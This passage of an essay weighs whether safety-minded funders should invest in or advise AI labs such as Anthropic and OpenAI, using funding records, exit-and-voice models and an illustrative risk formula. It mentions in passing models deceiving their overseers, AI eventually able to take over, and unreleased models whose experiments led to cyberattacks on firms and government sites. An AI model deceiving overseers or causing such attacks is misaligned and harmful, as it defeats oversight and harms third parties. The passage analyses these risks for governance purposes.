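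Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, before the listing, so that they would not profit personally from a sale. *The New York Times* reported that their stake would have been worth billions of dollars by November 2026. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, so much of the money may well go to them, but outsiders cannot check.

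In 2024, FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion. FTX had bought them for about $500 million, and the company was later valued at many times its price at the time of the sale. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors, so none of the profit went to safety. The buyers were mostly ordinary institutional investors, so any displacement of careless investors ended with the sale.

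### How much has gone to safety work

The clearest public record of Tallinn's giving is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on his behalf. Its grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said in 2025 that about half of his philanthropy did not appear there, which would suggest he gave very roughly $80 million in total in 2024. Some of that went to causes other than AI. He said he could not give more partly because much of his wealth was hard to sell and partly because of cryptocurrency prices.

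These grants support only the case for investing for profit. They aren't evidence that he influenced Anthropic, because he could have made the same grants even if the company had ignored everything he told it.

Much larger sums may come from people inside Anthropic. Pollard reports that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund. But this money belongs to the founders and the company, and the founders would have owned shares no matter who invested in 2021. The money is not all for AI safety either, and charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare hope for a share. Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

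Anthropic can already spend what it raised. According to its closing notice (Anthropic, 2026), it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, which comes to about $93.5 billion. That includes extra shares that the banks running the sale had the right to buy. Even without them, the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Zinner estimates that Anthropic kept about $117 billion, counting the private sale and subtracting fees and the money that went to selling shareholders. The company plans to use it for general purposes, including computing power and infrastructure.

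That is nearly seven times Tallinn's entire fortune and more than a thousand times his estimated giving in 2024. The gap does not prove that the policy did harm. A dollar of safety research may achieve far more than a dollar of computing power takes away, though nobody knows the ratio. Most of the $117 billion would also have gone into AI without him if other investors had been ready to fund Anthropic in 2021. But if the early investors made it even 1% more likely that the company would get this far, their share of the listing money alone is nearly $1.2 billion, or about 15 years of Tallinn's giving at the 2024 rate.

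He can afford to give much more now that his Anthropic shares trade on a stock market. If he is right that the danger is only a few years away, he will have to give it quickly. Five more years of giving at the 2024 rate would total about $400 million, or a little over 2% of his wealth.

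## The case for staying outside

OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion by 2017, so Open Philanthropy had gained its board seat for $30 million, roughly 3% of the total. Some people thought this was surprisingly cheap, but the essayist Ben Hoffman thought the low price was the problem in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously public approval from a funder known for worrying about AI.

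By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had received $500,000, one-sixtieth of the grant's size.

One reader asked why OpenAI would need anyone's approval, since it already had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted. Hoffman replied that someone deciding a year later where to donate or work would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take this as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety groups, so if none of them openly criticised OpenAI, that person might assume they all approved.

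Another reader pointed out that pledges are not cash, and that $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman thought this would make the grant worse, because the money would greatly expand an organisation he believed was increasing the danger. A funder therefore loses some reputation if the grant is small for the lab, and speeds up progress if it is large. OpenAI's spending suggests the grant was large. The lab spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of its costs.

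Hoffman's argument shows that a board seat obtained for little money can have a hidden downside, but not that the downside outweighs the benefits. He accepted that OpenAI might also have valued Karnofsky's advice, though he noted that it could have invited him to talk without giving him a seat. But Open Philanthropy wanted a part in the lab's decisions, and an invited guest would have had no vote.

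The harm done by the endorsement depends on how many people acted on it. In 2024, a critic of the grant wrote that Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI had led people to work at the lab, judging from conferences and job boards. Another participant in the discussion thought that years of capabilities work by such people would be worth far more to the lab than $30 million. Nobody has counted these people or worked out how many would have joined OpenAI anyway.

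### Wei Dai's refusal

An investor's reputation can also make a lab more credible. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans or its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that might bias his thinking and speech in favour of Anthropic.

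Wei Dai could decline to invest in Anthropic without believing that he could stop it. Tallinn defends his own investment mainly by arguing that venture capitalists would otherwise have supplied the money. Someone can accept this argument and still decline to invest, just as a doctor might refuse to buy tobacco shares while knowing that someone else will buy them.

Tallinn thought it was a fair criticism of his policy that he should choose as if he were deciding for everyone in a similar position. Suppose ten safety-minded investors are each considering a $10 million stake in a new lab, and the lab could easily replace any one of them. Each can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing. But if all ten refuse, the lab has to raise $100 million from strangers, and it loses the support of the people its first recruits are most likely to trust.

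Wei Dai did not rely on this argument. He suspected that people's decisions are too weakly connected for one investor's choice to determine what the others do, because people differ in their ethics, appetite for risk and trust in the founders. If he is right, a joint refusal requires somebody to organise it.

### Should anyone have helped to start Anthropic?

The critic whom Tallinn answered on LessWrong in September 2025 thought people worried about AI should have organised exactly that. In a long essay, the critic argued that Anthropic's founders had "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists", meaning that the founders sincerely worried about safety but repeatedly made choices that sped AI up. The critic acknowledged that the essay was deliberately one-sided.

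Much of the evidence comes from before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. The critic, drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, said Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as a large project. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted OpenAI to get far ahead and then hold the model back while researchers made it safe. Instead, OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and its researchers published papers on the model and on how performance improves with size.

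The critic guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. Google had invented the transformer, but according to Hao, its leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies and investors also held back until then. This is fairly good evidence that the race could have started later, though nobody can know by how much. But it counts mainly against people who helped OpenAI in its early years, including Open Philanthropy, and much less against those who invested in Anthropic in 2021.

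The critic complained that Anthropic had given the impression it would not push capabilities forward, and then competed on them. The critic thought safety-minded people should have coordinated in 2021 to stop another developer from getting started. The critic admitted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that those people would have lost both their influence over the company and any profits.

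In the exchange with Tallinn, the critic also accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway. This weakens the case for a boycott considerably, because if the money was replaceable, a boycott would have had to work mainly by depriving Anthropic of staff and goodwill.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong. The employee did not consider Hao a reliable source on Anthropic, disagreed with the critic about whether the company had published important safety research, and thought commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. They also kept a written list of events that would make them resign, including the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement.

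The employee's inside knowledge and willingness to resign deserve some weight. But the employee said they had no time for a detailed reply and relied partly on non-public information, so outsiders cannot tell which of the critic's claims they could refute.

Another reader objected to the remedy, arguing that if people who fear AI refuse to work on it, the first result is to leave the work to researchers who care less about the danger. The reader thought any slowdown would be a smaller, secondary effect, and asked how much time a boycott would have to save to make up for handing the most advanced work to careless people.

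When careful researchers leave an existing lab, the lab loses their caution, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants them to leave. It is less of a problem for the critic's proposal, because Anthropic's founders had already left OpenAI, and the choice in 2021 was whether to add another lab. It also applies less directly to investors, since declining to invest does not remove any careful researchers. But the critic's proposal leaves open what Anthropic's founders would have done instead. If they had gone into universities or government, the leading labs might have fewer careful people today.

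The critic also suggested that investors who don't refuse could publish their concerns about the company before buying shares. Engineers could read these concerns before deciding whether to work there, and executives would find it harder to ignore criticism from their own backers. Publishing them would also reduce the problem Hoffman described, because an investor who has publicly listed a lab's faults is less likely to seem to endorse it.

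### Why former insiders want regulation

Because staying out of a lab does not make it safer, people who refuse a seat need another way to change what labs do, and most look to law and public pressure. Two former OpenAI directors have made the best-known case for this approach: Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Both left the board in November 2023, after it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then reinstated him within days.

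Six months after removing Altman, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued in *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board* that private companies cannot reliably protect the public while under pressure to make profits. OpenAI was a good test because its founders had set it up as a nonprofit with a duty to humanity. If even that structure could not withstand the pressure, they saw little reason to trust other companies. They wanted governments to start building effective rules. They also stood by their decision to remove Altman, according to Business Insider.

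Two of their successors on the board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in *The Economist* that they did not accept this account of events at OpenAI. Toner and McCauley had lost a bitter dispute, and one company's failure cannot prove that every company will fail or that governments would do better. Their argument is persuasive mainly because they had far more power than most investors or advisers get, and still concluded that it was not enough.

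Toner had already made some of her proposals in a TED talk in April 2024, a month before the article. According to OODA Loop, she called for outside "AI auditors" to inspect companies' work so that companies would no longer be "grading their own homework". She also wanted a system for reporting incidents.

Both women testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). McCauley had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investor pressure. She testified that the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). According to AIChief, she said it is "very suboptimal" for one chief executive to make all the decisions while the public good is at stake, and concluded, as she had in 2024, that governments should regulate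 advanced AI more strongly.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the same jury that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products. She left after learning in 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. Her testimony supports what Toner and McCauley wrote about commercial pressure, though Musk's lawyers, who called her as a witness, had an interest in showing that OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

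### What outside pressure has achieved

The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI against Musk, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), after OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about and supported its plans for a for-profit arm and had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. Even a co-founder and major early donor could not get a court to enforce what he saw as the lab's original promise, but the trial put the testimony of former insiders on the public record.

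Public officials have achieved more. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have reduced its nonprofit to a minority shareholder focused on grant-making. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not accept this, and the nonprofit kept both its control of the company and a safety committee that can halt a release. OpenAI must also meet regularly with the attorneys general's staff and warn them of changes that could weaken their oversight.

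The public also lost the earlier arrangement, under which the nonprofit alone was to govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The company can now sell such a system like any other product, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator whose group campaigned against the original plan, thought the result was much better than that plan but worse than what OpenAI had promised at its founding. He believed public campaigning had given the attorneys general the confidence to take on a rich opponent.

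The European Union goes further, giving officials legal powers over every large developer that sells there. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

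These powers may not cover some of the most dangerous work. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law forum, argued that rules about products cannot reach the choices companies make internally. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, gave examples from that summer, when AI companies' badly designed experiments with unreleased models led to cyberattacks on other firms and on government websites. MacCarthy and Beier wanted policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific standards for how labs develop and test their systems.

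In the United States, the federal government has relied more on voluntary promises. The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported this in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Toner had asked for outside auditors more than two years earlier, but the companies will choose and pay these auditors themselves.

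The government has also shown that it can act abruptly. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). No minority investor could have stopped those models. But people who want safety laws cannot assume that a government will use such power for the reasons they would choose.

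A strict federal law still looks difficult to pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that members of the new Congress want tougher rules, but any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argued that the states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to act if Congress does not.

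The counterfactual test for investors also applies to campaigners. The attorneys general might have stopped OpenAI's first plan without Whitmer's group, and the cyberattacks may have done more than years of advocacy to make companies accept auditors. Still, outside pressure has produced rules that several companies must follow or have promised to follow. A director can usually change only one company, and if that company becomes more careful, it may lose customers to a careless rival.

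### Whether the same people can do both

Someone with a seat may depend on outside pressure for much of their power. Christiano can help block a release at OpenAI because the attorneys general insisted on a strong safety committee. If everyone who cared about safety had focused on getting seats in 2025, the seat he took a year later might have given him much less power.

Campaigners also depend on people who have been inside the labs. Toner, McCauley and Campbell could describe OpenAI's failings because they had seen them. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). None of them had to fund a lab to learn what they knew. The need for insiders is a reason for some careful people to work in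 labs or sit on their boards, but a much weaker reason to give labs money.

The two approaches conflict when a lab lobbies against the laws that its safety-minded supporters want. In 2024, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest future models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Anthropic asked lawmakers to let the state enforce this requirement only after harm had occurred. The critic of Anthropic's founders saw the request as an attempt to avoid accountability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state might write bad ones into law. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic gave it cautious support, but the governor vetoed it.

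Whoever was right, lawmakers had reason to listen to a company with a reputation for caution. Investors and advisers who add to that reputation make the company's lobbying more effective, including when they disagree with it. (In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, so this influence can also protect regulation.)

People who take a seat or buy shares can reduce the conflict by publicly supporting laws that the lab opposes. In 2023, soon after becoming a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Christiano wrote that companies' voluntary safety policies were no substitute for regulation and that the public should demand more. Tallinn openly campaigns for a halt. This would be harder for an ordinary company director, who owes duties to the company, than for Christiano, who now sits on the board of a nonprofit whose purpose is to benefit humanity.

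## When influence outweighs the money's direct effect

Someone who would take a board seat and someone who would refuse it may both think that the money speeds the lab up a little and that the seat brings some influence. They disagree about how large these effects are, and writing the choice as a sum shows which amounts matter.

Gain = p × q × b + k

Harm = (1 − r) × s × h + e

Gain and harm are both expressed in percentage points of catastrophe risk. The example values below are illustrative guesses, because nobody has measured them.

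| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a decisive choice comes up while the funder holds the seat | 0.3 |
| q | Chance that the seat changes that choice | 0.05 |
| b | Fall in the risk of catastrophe if it does | 1 point |
| k | Value of what the funder learns inside the lab | 0 |
| r | Share of the money that others would have supplied | 0.9 or 0.5 |
| s | Months of speed-up the money buys if nobody else would have supplied it | 1 |
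| h | Added risk for each month of speed-up | 0.1 point |
| e | Cost of the endorsement and of the funder's lost independence | 0 |

The gain is 0.3 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.015 points. If others would have supplied 90% of the money, the harm is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 points, and the funder should take the seat. If they would have supplied only half, the harm is 0.05 points, more than three times the gain, and the funder should decline.

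Setting gain equal to harm gives the smallest q that justifies the seat:

q = [(1 − r) × s × h + e − k] / (p × b)

To break even with the example values, a funder whose money is 90% replaceable needs a 1 in 30 chance of changing the decisive choice. The required chance rises to 1 in 6 if the money is 50% replaceable, and to 1 in 3 if the lab couldn't get it anywhere else. If the chance of changing the choice (q) is fixed at 0.05, the seat breaks even when the replaceable share (r) is 0.85.

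The calculation does not include the seat's dollar cost. By Karnofsky's 2018 benchmark, that cost would hardly matter, since the gain in the example is about 1,200 times what would justify a $30 million grant.

Karnofsky's defence of the OpenAI grant relies on q and b being large. He also thought h was small in the early years. Tallinn relies mainly on r, and can also add the safety work his profits fund to the gain. Hoffman and Wei Dai give much more weight to e, which counts against funding even if all the money is replaceable.

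The gain is easy to overestimate because p, q and b are multiplied together. A funder who overestimates each by a factor of three will overestimate their product by a factor of 27.

### An adviser who brings no money

If an adviser gives no money, s is zero and e is the only harm, so the adviser should accept if p × q × b + k is greater than e. If an adviser has a 1% chance of changing the decisive choice, a fifth of the director's chance in the example, the gain is 0.003 points, and even a small harm from the endorsement could cancel it. A famous adviser whom nobody listens to therefore does more harm than good, because the lab still gets full use of the name. Christiano's position at OpenAI looks much better by this test, because his committee can halt a release.

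The harm may be greater if the adviser does work that the lab would otherwise have paid for. The forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) assumes that labs buy safety work for commercial reasons, to protect their brand and avoid lawsuits and regulation. On that assumption, a lab keeps buying safety work until the next dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. Anyone who supplies the same work cheaply adds almost no safety, and the lab can spend the savings on developing capabilities faster.

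The post's author thinks this saving is small, because labs' safety budgets are small. For an adviser, it matters more that q should count only choices the lab would otherwise have made differently. A lab would probably try to stop its chatbot from embarrassing the company even without advice. Advice is more likely to change the lab's choices if it concerns a danger that wouldn't drive away customers until it was too late.

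### The threat to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for how people respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A director who argues for more testing is using voice, and an investor who sells in protest is using exit.

Gehlbach (2006) turned Hirschman's argument into a mathematical model in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*. In that model, a member loses something by leaving, and the leaders can prevent the departure by choosing a policy the member likes better. Voice also has a downside for the member, but it secures the member a share of what both sides gain by avoiding the departure. If the leaders would lose little when a member leaves, there is little to share.

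If a funder's money is easy to replace, investing it does less harm, but the lab also has less reason to listen to that funder. A higher r therefore tends to lower q. In the example with r at 0.9, the harm is 0.01 points. If the lab's indifference lowers q from 0.05 to 0.03, the gain falls to 0.009 points and the seat is no longer worth taking.

Some kinds of influence do not depend on the lab needing the money. A director may have a vote, a veto or a good argument. A respected funder can also threaten to resign publicly, which will worry a lab that values the funder's approval. But if the lab values that approval highly, the funder's endorsement was probably already helping it, so e is larger too.

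Staying on the board is poor evidence that a director has influence. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, the members who show loyalty do so because they have no power to do anything else. A director who stays after losing several votes may be patient and constructive, or may have no better option.

### When small shareholders can win a vote

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) reaches a much more hopeful result. It models firms that can either pollute or pay extra to be clean. Some investors care at least a little about other people's welfare, and the rest care only about money. Shareholders hold a binding vote on whether their firm should become clean.

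Suppose a firm has n equal shareholders. Becoming clean costs d and prevents harm worth H. A shareholder who gives other people's welfare a weight of λ, compared with 1 for their own, votes for the change if

λ × [H − (1 − 1/n) × d] > d/n

The left-hand side is the benefit to everyone else minus the other shareholders' losses. The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Anyone who cares at all about other people will then vote for the change whenever H is greater than d. The vote therefore produces the best result for society if most shareholders care even slightly, though voice changes nothing if most do not care at all.

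Broccardo and colleagues applied this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. The estimated harm from releasing it was $350 million. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont and would have borne $3.8 million of the cost, so it would have voted to incinerate only if λ was above about 0.01. An investor with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 would have lost 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family had any part in DuPont's decision.

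Exit, or selling shares, is less effective in this model. When caring investors sell their stakes in a polluting firm, the price falls and selfish investors buy the shares, much as venture capitalists might replace a safety-minded backer. If cleaning up a firm costs $4 million, nobody sells unless the most caring investors value the benefit to other people at $3 million or more.

The hopeful result about voting does not apply to the leading AI labs, because a small owner there cannot win a vote by persuading other small owners. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% would outvote all other shareholders combined. At OpenAI, only the Foundation appoints directors. Broccardo and colleagues consider voice infeasible when someone holds a majority of the votes or the company is privately held. They also expect founders who foresee shareholder campaigns to protect themselves in advance, for instance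 by issuing two classes of shares with different voting power.

Safety-minded shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders under its voting rules, so they have to persuade them. That does not mean the founders are careless, but like the Bronfmans, and unlike the investor who would lose 19 cents, they have a lot of money at stake. At the listing price, a delay that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would cost the seven founders about $14 billion, or $2.8 billion counting only the fifth of their shares they have not promised to give away.

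The model also assumes that everyone knows what becoming clean would cost and how much harm it would prevent. In an AI lab, directors who all care about safety may disagree about whether a three-month delay would reduce the danger at all.

Broccardo and colleagues do see one advantage in exit for a small, highly motivated group. The press may cover a shareholder vote twice, when the company announces it and when the votes are counted, but it can report an exit campaign each time another famous person joins. This favours a public refusal or resignation over a quiet one. But publicity can help a campaign with a bad aim, so a campaign's success does not prove that the campaigners were right.

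### Paying a firm to behave better

A funder with few votes might instead offer money if the lab acts more carefully. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) worked out when such an offer changes what a firm does. In their model, an entrepreneur needs outside money and can choose a clean technology or a more profitable dirty one. Profit-seeking investors have unlimited money and do not care which the entrepreneur chooses. A single socially responsible fund can offer its own terms.

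Suppose a factory would make $12 million in profit and cause $8 million of harm with dirty technology, or make $10 million and cause $1 million of harm with clean technology. An owner who cares only about profit will choose the dirty technology, and ordinary investors will pay for it. To change the owner's mind, the fund has to make up the $2 million in lost profit, which would prevent $7 million of harm.

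The fund will make this offer only if it compares the harm with what would happen without its money. A fund that just wants its portfolio to look clean will buy shares in firms that were going to be clean anyway, which changes nothing. The fund must also accept a financial loss, because if the deal were profitable, ordinary investors would already have offered it.

Open Philanthropy gave up any financial return on its grant to OpenAI, so the grant meets the second condition. But the money was general support, and Open Philanthropy did not specify any change in behaviour that OpenAI had to make in exchange.

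Tallinn and Moskovitz made enormous profits on Anthropic, but their investments could still have had an effect. The model uses the return they could expect when they bought the shares, and in 2021 Anthropic might well have failed. However, if venture capitalists would have bought the same shares on the same terms, as Tallinn believes, his money did not make Anthropic more cautious. Any effect he had would then have come from persuading the founders, which the model leaves out.

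Oehmke and Opp also derived a social profitability index, which a fund with limited money can use to rank firms. The index divides the benefit of changing a firm by the money the fund must put in. A very dirty firm can rank above a fairly clean one because the benefit depends on how much harm the fund prevents. Among firms that would otherwise stay dirty, those with more conscientious owners rank higher, since the fund needs less money to persuade them to change. But if an owner is conscientious enough to choose the clean technology without help, the firm's score drops to zero.

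Praise for a lab's founders can both strengthen and weaken the case for funding them. If Anthropic's founders were already determined to be careful in 2021, their backers changed little by funding them. The backers made the most difference if the founders were willing to be careful but could not quite afford to be.

A conditional deal also depends on behaviour that outsiders can check. An inspector can see whether a factory is running its incinerator, but a contract requiring a lab to train only models that will not deceive their overseers is much harder to write, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will deceive them.

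The model's other troublesome assumption is that clean production does society more good than harm. In the model, the fund's best way to reward a clean firm that is short of money is to help it grow. People who would stay outside AI labs may doubt that anyone yet has a clean way to build very powerful AI. If they are right, paying a careful lab to grow increases the danger.

### What the sum leaves out

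**Influence can fade.** In Oehmke and Opp's model, the firm chooses its technology once and the fund pays for control once, but a lab makes new choices with every model and raises more money as it grows. A more realistic estimate of the gain calculates p × q × b for each year and adds the results. If q starts at 0.05 and halves every two years, it will be about 0.006 after six years. A 30% chance of a decisive choice in that year would then be worth less than 0.002 points. Anthropic's public offering in 2026 raised about 750 times as much as the round Tallinn led in 2021, so his share of the funding became much smaller. The lab still keeps whatever head start the early money gave it.

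**Funders may act together.** *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Applying that assumption to investments in labs can change whether influence outweighs the money's direct effect.

Suppose ten funders are each in the example's position with r at 0.9, so each sees a gain of 0.015 points and a harm of 0.01. If their chances of changing the decisive choice are independent, their ten seats together have about a 40% chance of changing it, and the joint gain is 0.12 points. However, other investors might easily replace any one funder's money but only half of the money from all ten. The joint harm would then be 0.5 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, about four times the gain.

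Wei Dai doubted that one investor's choice is much evidence of what others will do. If he is right, each funder can reasonably calculate the effect of its own choice alone. But funders can influence each other directly. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, if the investors who care most value a clean-up highly enough, one large investor's decision to sell can lead all the others who care to sell too. A prominent funder should therefore consider how many others are likely to follow its decision to invest or refuse.

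The added risk per month, h, could be negative if the money helps a careful lab stay ahead of careless ones. The benefit, b, could also be negative if a well-meaning director presses for the wrong thing.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* argues that preventing small accidents while AI is still too weak to take over might delay the laws or treaty needed later, because accidents alarm companies and governments into putting more effort into safety. The author thinks such prevention work would be only slightly harmful, since smaller warnings might lead people to do it anyway. The argument also depends on governments responding well to accidents, and on someone noticing in time when AI has become too dangerous to let accidents happen. It is a weak reason to oppose safeguards, but it shows that making a lab safer now may not reduce the world's risk in the long run.

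Uncertainty about the sign makes research before the decision more valuable. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.3 points or −0.1, which still averages 0.1. With r at 0.5, the seat does 0.135 points of net harm in the first case and 0.065 points of net good in the second, so accepting it loses 0.035 points on average. A funder who could find out which case was true would accept the seat only in the second, and would gain 0.0325 points on average.

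Five questions of fact do most to decide the sum:

- Would the lab have had the money anyway, and how much faster did it go because of it? This determines r and s.
- What does a minority voice change? This determines q for a single director, an investor or an adviser.
- Does formal power hold when someone uses it? If the lab can get round a veto or replace the people who hold it, q is much lower than the legal documents suggest.
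- Does the role compromise the person who holds it? This is a large part of e, and it can lower q too if the person stops pressing for change.
- Do labs with safety-minded backers behave differently from other labs? If they do not, b is probably small, and helping such a lab get ahead is unlikely to make h negative.

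## Would the lab have had the money anyway?

Funders who argue that their money doesn't speed anything up are claiming that someone else would have paid. OpenAI's tax filings allow a partial test of that claim for Open Philanthropy's grant, because they record the lab's spending, donations and cash in the years the grant covered.

### How much $30 million was to OpenAI

The figures below come from *Openai Inc*, a page where the American newsroom ProPublica publishes the nonprofit's filings. The last two columns assume that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each of the three years.

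| Year | Spending | Donations received | $10 million as a share of spending | $10 million as a share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $33.2 million | 35% | 30% |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | $49.9 million | 19% | 20% |
| 2019 | $3.3 million (nonprofit only) | $33.6 million | – | 30% |

The 2019 spending figure is a poor measure of the whole lab's spending, because OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March of that year and the nonprofit's filing no longer covered most of the costs.

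The nonprofit received $130.5 million in donations between 2016 and 2019, so the full grant was nearly a quarter of the total. OpenAI (2024) gives similar figures, with less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk was suing OpenAI when it published these figures, so it had a motive to play down his part, but the filings support the total.

Most of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged never arrived, and only about 13% had come in by the end of 2019. By OpenAI's account, two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to announce $1 billion instead. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on the witness stand in April 2026 about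 whether he had backed out of his commitment.

The lab also had little in reserve. It began 2018 with $6.5 million in cash, according to the filing reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, and spent nearly eight times that over the year, so the cash alone would have lasted less than seven weeks. If Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI $10 million in 2017, then without that payment OpenAI would have run out of money in about November 2017, assuming nothing else changed.

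Other people stepped in when OpenAI ran short. In late 2017 Musk withheld funding during a dispute over who would control the planned for-profit company, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Altman had lent the lab $10 million at the start, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. YC Org, a charity linked to the startup investor Y Combinator, gave $16 million in 2017 (Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI* lists the grant). Another donor, whom the filing does not name, pledged $20 million that year and paid it in 2018.

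With backers like these, OpenAI was very unlikely to close for lack of $10 million a year. It is much less clear whether the backers would have replaced the full amount, because keeping a lab open takes less money than nearly doubling its spending in a year, as OpenAI did in 2018.

### What a poorer OpenAI would have done

One commenter in an online thread about the grant put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", after rereading messages from around 2016 and discussing it with Karnofsky. The commenter called the funders "we", so they were probably defending a decision they had some part in.

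The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have needed new money sooner and so would have created its for-profit arm before 2019. Alternatively, the original donors might have given more. The commenter even hoped that the grant had slowed AI down.

This hope makes some sense, because a company that can sell shares can raise far more than a charity can. Anything that delayed the for-profit arm also delayed the investors' billions. But $30 million covered about seven months of spending at the 2018 rate, and OpenAI was going to create that arm with or without Open Philanthropy. OpenAI says it had realised by early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and that later that year its leaders and Musk agreed to set up a for-profit company.

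A disagreement about control held it up in 2017. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. He later suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. If OpenAI had been running out of money, Musk's terms would have been harder to refuse. So the grant may have affected who ended up running OpenAI as well as how fast it progressed. Nobody can say whether a lab under Musk would have been safer.

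Another participant objected that hardly anyone believed OpenAI would not have existed without the grant. The worry was that a lab short of money has to accept worse terms, which might have slowed OpenAI down. Giving up a board seat seemed a large concession, so the participant asked why OpenAI would do it if it could get $30 million on easier terms. The commenter replied that young organisations routinely give seats to their main backers, and that Altman's offer was a friendly invitation, with "no worries if not". If that is right, OpenAI could easily have replaced the money. The reply also fits Ben Hoffman's suspicion that OpenAI wanted something other than cash from Open Philanthropy.

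A third participant compared research at the edge of the field to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing an outstanding result. The chance of at least one success in n draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

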